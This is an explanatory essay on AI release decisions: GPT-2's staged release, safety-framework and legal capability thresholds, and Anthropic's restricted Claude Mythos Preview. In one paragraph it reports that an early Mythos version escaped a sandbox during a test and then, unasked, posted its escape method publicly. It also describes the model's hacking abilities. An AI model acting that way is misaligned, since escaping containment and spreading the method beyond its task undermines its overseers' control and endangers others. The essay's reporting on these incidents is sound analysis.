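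Text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the full model, compared with 50% for guessing. A more advanced detector reached about 95% on the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a practical system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

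The standard is so high because most text online comes from people. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both human and machine-written posts. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990 human posts.

Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on text from a small version did worse on text from larger ones. This is a drawback of releasing smaller versions first, because defenders who have only a small version can't generate text from the larger ones to train detectors on. OpenAI reduced the problem in May by publishing hundreds of thousands of text samples from each of the four versions, including those it was withholding.

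Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements. The resulting models soon produced propaganda mostly consistent with each ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of it but almost never flagged human writing. The researchers suggested that experts could reasonably suspect a machine if the detector flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts. That holds only if the detector wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of human posts, which their sample was too small to establish.

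OpenAI also monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage of the announcement. This talk had declined by mid-May. A few people had explicit plans, but OpenAI saw nobody writing code to carry them out. It could not observe the most capable attackers, such as state agencies, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The monitoring was also weak evidence about the full model, because the public had only versions up to a quarter of its size until August.

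### Copies made during the delay

OpenAI acknowledged in February that others could reproduce its work, and said the delay would limit how many could do so at first. The next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai (Howard, 2019) estimated that an outsider could train the full model in a month with $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Someone with ten months could do it with about $20,000 of hardware. He expected the first copy to take at least a couple of months.

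Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of GPT-2 in June. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Google gave him free computing time, and he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He planned to publish the model on 1 July and asked people to change his mind. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not do so, but a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him not to publish by arguing that the field needed accepted safety norms before somebody built something truly dangerous. His copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2, so his decision did not affect anyone's safety.

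The most important copy of GPT-2 came from Brown University in late August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained a full-sized model using about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They published the model, which predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test sets.

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version on 20 August, it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-sized model. The Brown students did so within nine days. The delay therefore kept this level of ability from the public for about six months rather than nine, because a close substitute was free to download for the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its model. By November, others had released even larger models, and OpenAI said it had continued its staged release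 to provide a full test case.

Clark suspects that the delay encouraged people to copy the model to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown group's account partly supports this, since the group said it started because OpenAI had not released the model.

### The case against withholding

Many language researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some accused it of seeking publicity. Hugh Zhang of Stanford University gave the most detailed criticism in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He pointed out that OpenAI had hand-picked its examples and that even these contained contradictions, such as unicorns that had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. He thought none of the examples was good enough for a malicious user.

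Zhang also argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against technologies that deceive. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect people from them, but people learned to distrust photographs once everyone had heard of Photoshop. Public awareness is a weaker defence against spam and abusive posts, which can do harm through volume even if nobody believes them. Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date, but it never did.

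His other concern was open research, which depends on scientists being able to check and build on one another's work. The Brown group encountered a small version of this problem when it asked OpenAI's researchers several times for technical details, without success. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, said that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own text. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model also enables misuse, and that no detector is perfect. Their best detector was not based on GPT-2, which weakens Cohen's argument.

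Howard was undecided, but he raised what seems to be the most serious objection to withholding the model. The most likely dangerous user was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, and it could easily afford $100,000. Withholding the model would stop only people who could not afford that, including many who might build defences.

Clark answered the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity by saying that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI, and that OpenAI had to create one because none existed. Some critics accepted this. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

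### Results by OpenAI's own aims

OpenAI wanted time to study the risks, and it learned things that nobody had known in February. It is less clear that the findings affected its decisions. In August it released another version of the model and wrote in the same post that the credibility results had made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it published the full model, although it knew that extremists could adapt GPT-2 and that detectors fell short of its own standard. OpenAI had said that misuse or a partner's findings could change the plan, but it set no threshold, so nobody could tell which result would have been bad enough to change it.

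The delay probably prevented little harm. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills, and their monitoring suggested that these people were not ready to use the model. More capable attackers could train their own models. Clark wrote in 2024 that all the misuses on the 2019 list had eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems and with less serious effects than OpenAI had feared. Large-scale misuse came only with products that required no technical knowledge. The list omitted the most disruptive use, mass-producing low-quality text for money.

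Falling training costs would also soon have made a longer delay ineffective. Clark estimated that training a GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, put the cost at $73, down from $43,000. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, halving about every nine months.

The release was more successful as an attempt to establish a norm. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of GROVER, which could both write and detect fake news, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. But the episode also made later warnings easier to dismiss. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) greeted the final release with mockery. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2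 to Claude Mythos* recalled that the industry had scoffed at OpenAI, but said that this time there was real evidence of danger.

Clark now thinks OpenAI should have run experiments on each misuse before warning about it. For example, it had tested fake news but not impersonation. He still supports the original announcement's proposal that governments should systematically measure what AI systems can do and how widely they spread.

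## Thresholds in company policies and laws, and their first use with Claude Opus 4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but never said what result would have stopped the release. In 2023, developers began publishing safety frameworks to try to settle this in advance. The frameworks list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other major AI company had a framework of this kind. It based the policy's numbered levels on the US rules for handling dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered models with only early signs of dangerous abilities, which in Anthropic's view included Claude 2 and its main rivals. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able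 to copy itself and operate unaided. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were meant to put pressure on developers. A company has a strong reason to improve its security if it is not allowed to train its next model until it does.

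### Checkpoints along the curve

Anthropic spaced its tests by effective compute, the amount of training computation that would have produced an equally good model without any improvement in methods. If a developer doubles its compute and better methods make each operation three times as useful, effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic committed to testing for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase, even during a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's first draft framework, from December 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for a sixfold one.

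A model could still become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early. It aimed for them to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model only just avoided triggering one test, its effective compute might grow fourfold before the next. That would leave a margin of 6/4, or 1.5, within which training could continue while the evaluators worked.

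How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln k / ln g years to grow by a factor of k. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which progress is twice as fast as normal, so effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. The table applies those two rates to the 2023 rules.

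| | 9-fold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests (fourfold growth) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to use up the full margin (sixfold growth) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left in the worst case (1.5-fold growth) | 67 days | 34 days |
| Margin left in the worst case after 30 days of testing | 1.25-fold | 1.05-fold |

A month is a realistic time for testing, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) aimed to finish the tests and make the decision in about a month. At the faster pace, the evaluators would report just as the model reached the dangerous level.

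When progress speeds up, the fourfold rule requires tests sooner, but the calendar rule's interval stays the same. Anthropic lengthened that interval from three months to six in October 2024, after it had finished one round of tests three days late and decided that rushed tests were worse than less frequent ones. At 81-fold growth a year, six months brings a ninefold increase, which is more than the whole margin. The fourfold rule would normally require a test well before then, but the calendar rule is meant to cover gains that effective compute doesn't capture, such as better prompts and tools.

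It was also unclear whether the margin was sixfold. Anthropic planned to test autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm went off when it passed half of the tasks. The alarm was sensitive, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would pass a task about half the time, but how far below the danger level it would go off was a matter of judgement. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale.

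Where abilities appear suddenly, a sixfold increase in compute can greatly improve performance. On the earlier benchmark where scores jumped from 1% to 80%, the fitted curve implies that six times the compute would raise the weakest model's score from 1% to about 32%, if compute rises in proportion to model size.

### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model reached the relevant threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them.

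"Significantly" has no number attached, and the choice between "and" and "or" also matters. The policy uses "create/obtain and deploy", while a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) uses "obtaining, producing, or deploying". A model that helped with only one stage would meet the second wording more easily than the first.

The tests covered biology most thoroughly. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), they included questioning by experts, long virology tasks, knowledge questions and an "uplift trial", which measures how much a model improves people's performance. In the trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its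 safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

This trial is closer to the wording of the threshold than a multiple-choice test, but the groups were small. If individual scores typically vary by 20 percentage points, chance alone produces a typical difference of about 9 points between the averages of two groups of nine. Such a trial can detect a large effect, but it can't show precisely where a model is relative to a threshold. A written plan also tests knowledge much better than practical skill, and the experts Anthropic consulted described the real process as skill-intensive and prone to failure. Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether tests like these measure a model's potential to help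 amateurs develop biological weapons.

The results were mixed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that experts saw substantially more risk in parts of the acquisition process, but that the model made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. Opus 4 did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on short computational biology tasks and clearly better on some other tests. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

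Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could show this for Sonnet 3.7, and it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the new generation, did not come near the threshold either. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out.

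This rule makes sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger, and here a false alarm would do fairly little harm. Anthropic had begun preparing the safeguards after releasing Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. That preparation is good evidence that a developer can use a trend to act early, but weaker evidence that it can tell where the threshold is, because Anthropic was still trying to determine whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards when it released the model.

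### A general release with added safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public with new safeguards, mainly classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information in real time. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting techniques that reliably get around a model's restrictions, because it expected an attacker to need help with many steps over a long time. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

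Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, monitored conversations after the fact and planned to fix newly discovered weaknesses within days or weeks. It staged the release by function rather than by user group, although approved organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocks.

ASL-3 also required better protection against theft, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights (its parameters). At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take almost 12 days, which would give the company time to notice.

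Anthropic had narrowed this security standard in the same month. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective from 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, while the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it shows that a developer can change the requirements just as it has to meet them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the commitments were voluntary and that the US had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

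Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it was unsure whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them if the model turned out not to. By July 2026 that doubt had passed, and Anthropic's policy was to maintain or improve the safeguards for models with this ability.

### OpenAI's first "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for a user, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with this rating. The threshold for the rating was that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and calls the rating precautionary. A few weeks later,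 OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

ChatGPT agent's test results were not clearly different from those of earlier models. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that it answered 4 of 10 questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. A model with a true success rate of 15% would get at least four right by luck about 5% of the time, and OpenAI also ran other tests. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the two models performed similarly on the dangerous-capability tests overall. It also points out that OpenAI, which had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, now argued that its safeguards made them safe.

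Once a company assumes that a model may be dangerous, tests of its safeguards matter more than further tests of its knowledge. The estimate of the danger also remains uncertain. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would develop a biological weapon.

### How the company frameworks differ

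Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In 2023 it had said that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse dangerous models of its own. It now gives more weight to competition, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others do not. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is under control.

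Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has four main thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and automated research. This version largely replaces the numbered levels with written arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

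GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The new policy probably describes what Anthropic will do more accurately, but a threshold that no longer commits the company to stopping also puts less pressure on it to have safeguards ready.

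OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" and lower alert thresholds that give it time to respond. The September 2025 version of its framework requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of the relevant levels.

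These differences make it hard to compare companies. OpenAI's "High" level and Anthropic's ASL-3 both concern people with little training, but the wording, the tests and the required safeguards differ, and each company judges its own results.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws need a threshold that outsiders can check, and most base it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

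California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that match industry practice became law.

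Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model crosses the European threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

Better algorithms make training-compute thresholds less effective over time. If they make training three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. A dangerous model could then fall below a threshold that would once have covered it. Reasoning models create another gap because they gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which is not part of training. Caputo argues that the European rule, which counts the "cumulative compute" used for training,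 may miss the real source of these models' abilities unless regulators interpret the phrase quite broadly. California's definition includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to answer questions.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute has practical advantages over capability tests. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, and regulators can track the chips and energy a large run needs. A capability test requires a model that already exists, and its result depends on how hard the testers try. Caputo notes that a high compute threshold also spares small companies. Regulators can also use scaling laws to estimate roughly how good the next model will be.

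Companies use a measure called effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms but can only be calculated by the developer. Outsiders can verify raw compute, although it is a worse guide to how dangerous a model is. Raw compute is therefore better suited to deciding who must run tests than to deciding which models are safe. The AI Act partly accounts for this by letting the European Commission also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and by requiring the Commission to keep the criteria up to date.

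### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's proposal of 10 June 2026 also uses compute to decide which models need testing. A qualified third party would test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the US. He says he previously supported only transparency laws because rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the most important ones.

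The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may become necessary. Without one, a company with $400 million in revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt, however dangerous its model.

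Covered developers would have to give an independent evaluator their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and the evaluator would publish a review. If the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second option would make enforcement depend on the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. It proposes licensing and rating evaluators and assigning them at random, so that developers cannot choose the most lenient one.

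The framework gives figures for compute, revenue and spending to define who must be tested, but none for the "significant" risk that counts as failing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes a proposal that OpenAI published eight days earlier for being far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods and thresholds. This gap is serious in light of the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic could act on its own doubts about a model, but a court asked to uphold a ban would probably want firmer evidence.

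Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance through strict rules, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Economists call the first regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. That concern has some basis, because Anthropic already publishes risk reports at least every six months, the interval it proposes for everyone. The requirement would add little work for Anthropic, while rivals would have to build the same process from scratch.

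Several parts of Anthropic's proposal, however, would be odd choices for a company that mainly wanted to keep out small competitors. The revenue and spending tests exempt start-ups, the agency could block Anthropic's own models, and compliance would not protect the company from lawsuits. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its proposal.

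The proposal could have a larger effect on big developers of open-weight models, because they could not comply with an order to restrict a model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that a model with released weights might be unable to pass the ASL-3 tests of its safeguards, because users could easily remove them. The proposal would therefore benefit companies like Anthropic that keep their weights private. But this advantage follows from a real difference in risk, so it does not show that the rule is wrong.

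## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump above the trend and a restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks under the policy remained low, including those from biological weapons and automated research. Hacking is not among the policy's four main thresholds, so Anthropic had set no level of hacking ability in advance that would stop a release. OpenAI had likewise set no stopping point for GPT-2.

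### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic based its argument on both the model's ability and the pace of progress. Mythos Preview was finding flaws that people had missed for decades, and Anthropic wrote in the announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. In a video published the same day, Amodei said that "more powerful models are going to come from us and from others".

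*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work. Other leading developers were also trying to improve these general abilities and were likely to catch up. Withholding one model could only delay the spread of these hacking skills, so the plan was to use the delay for repairs.

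Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February. Tests over the following weeks showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and that the company used feedback from early users to decide how to launch it.

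The internal review addressed the danger that the model could cause harm while in use inside the company, which restricting customer access does not prevent. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents of this kind involved early versions, and that later training was among its most effective at preventing them. But the early versions were already in use inside the company, and some outside testers also had access.

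Anthropic did not intend to restrict such abilities forever. It planned to try new filters on a less capable Opus model before offering models of this class widely. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic openly ranked Opus 4.7 below the withheld Mythos Preview.

### Project Glasswing

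Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations, including these partners, had access at the start. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own code and open-source software, testing finished programs and staging mock attacks on their own systems.

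Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens, or an average of 16 billion for each of 50 organisations. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits for finding flaws were therefore worth 25 times as much as the donations to groups that would have to help repair many of them, although the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price.

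Anthropic monitored partners' use but did not block it. It used classifiers to look for prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, for risky work with some legitimate purposes, and for routine security work that could also help an attacker. Blocking would have hindered defensive work, because a defender often has to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the risky ones in a general release.

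The arrangement therefore relied on choosing trustworthy partners. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Before the launch, it had also briefed US officials, including some at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate the model, but that it was unclear whether the government had accepted.

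### Evidence of a cybersecurity threshold

Standard hacking tests had become too easy to show the upper limit of Mythos Preview's skill. Anthropic tested the model on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a set of security competition puzzles, and it solved each one in all ten attempts.

CyberGym was more informative. In each task, a model gets a description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. That 16-point difference is too large to be chance, which could explain perhaps three points with that many tasks.

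The models differed most in their ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave them 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the Firefox browser and allowed five attempts from each group. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 1%. Anthropic also gave half credit for partial control of the program, but complete attacks are the better measure of danger because an attack that almost works does much less harm.

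The 250 attempts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the barrier that normally isolates it from the rest of the computer. The results therefore show a large gain in skill, but not how often the model would succeed against an up-to-date browser.

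Outside testers, unnamed in Anthropic's account of these tests, tried the model on simulated computer networks. It was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* describes this as "days of work", which the system card does not support. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date isolated environment. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce, so that limit may account for these failures as much as the model's abilities do.

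Anthropic also reported finding thousands of serious flaws in real software, including some in every major operating system and browser. One in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios.

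Such counts are hard to compare because they depend on how much code a developer searches and how much computing power it uses. A flaw's age shows that earlier methods missed it, but Opus 4.6 might have found it in an equally thorough search. On the day of the announcement, 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic had not reported how many had been validated. It published cryptographic hashes for many of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it lets anyone check later that the document existed on that date and has not changed.

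By convention, security researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix is available. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* therefore describes published flaws as a lagging indicator of what models can do. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. That number makes the original claim hard to dismiss as invented, but it also reflects the work of about 50 organisations with generous budgets.

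The results support a capability threshold in a limited sense. Of two models released or announced two months apart, the earlier rarely built a working attack on the test browser, while the later did so routinely. The evidence that this made serious harm feasible is good for poorly defended networks but thin for well-defended ones.

### Measuring the jump

Anthropic used the AECI to measure whether the model as a whole was ahead of the trend, which hacking results do not show. The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and adds many private benchmarks. The calculation covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two datasets, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

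Anthropic then calculated a slope ratio in the following steps:

1. Keep only the models that set a new record for the company when they appeared.
2. Choose one of them as a breakpoint.
3. Fit one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to those after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace. Anthropic wanted the test mainly to rule out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because AI cannot be accelerating capabilities that are not accelerating. A ratio above 1 shows that progress has sped up, but the cause still has to be explained.

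Anthropic tried three breakpoints. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The second increase is less reliable than it looks because Mythos Preview is then the only model after the breakpoint, so its score and date determine the whole result.

Both are uncertain. The same article gives scores of roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart. A gain of 8 points in the 61 days between 5 February and 7 April is about 48 points a year, which would make the ratio about 3 instead of 4.3. The author suspects an error in reading the chart.

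The date matters even more for a model that never had a general release. Anthropic's staff were using an early version 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out. If that version had been as good as the final one, the 8-point gain would work out to 154 points a year. If Anthropic had waited until 10 August to announce the same model, the gain would have matched the old trend.

Distance from the trend line is a steadier measure because it does not require a breakpoint. In April, after releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, equal to less than four weeks, and Anthropic considered that gap normal variation.

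This also gives a better estimate of how much progress Anthropic had made in two months. Adding those two months to the five-month lead gives about seven months of progress, somewhat less than the 8.6 months that the steepest slope ratio implies.

### An estimate of 87 hours

*Over eight months of progress in two* went on to convert the jump into a METR time horizon. It started with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, assumed that horizons had been doubling every three months, and treated the jump as 8.6 months of progress. That makes 2.86 doublings, or

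12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

The author called the numbers extremely uncertain and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. The calculation uses the steepest of the slope ratios, and small changes to either assumption change the result considerably, as the first four rows below show.

| Basis of the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 8.6 months of progress, doubling every three months | 87 hours |
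| 7.1 months of progress, doubling every three months | 62 hours |
| 7.1 months of progress, doubling every 131 days | 38 hours |
| 3.7 months of progress (slope ratio of 1.86), doubling every three months | 28 hours |
| Donahue's fit to benchmark scores | 16 hours |
| METR's tests of an early version | At least 16 hours |

Donahue (2026) published the 16-hour forecast in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* on the day of the announcement. It was based on the close relationship between combined benchmark scores and METR's time horizons for 14 reasoning models (R² = 0.977). *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, used a similar calculation with an even closer fit (R² above 0.99), but forecast 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. These forecasts conflict, so a close fit to past models evidently still allows large errors in predicting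 the next one.

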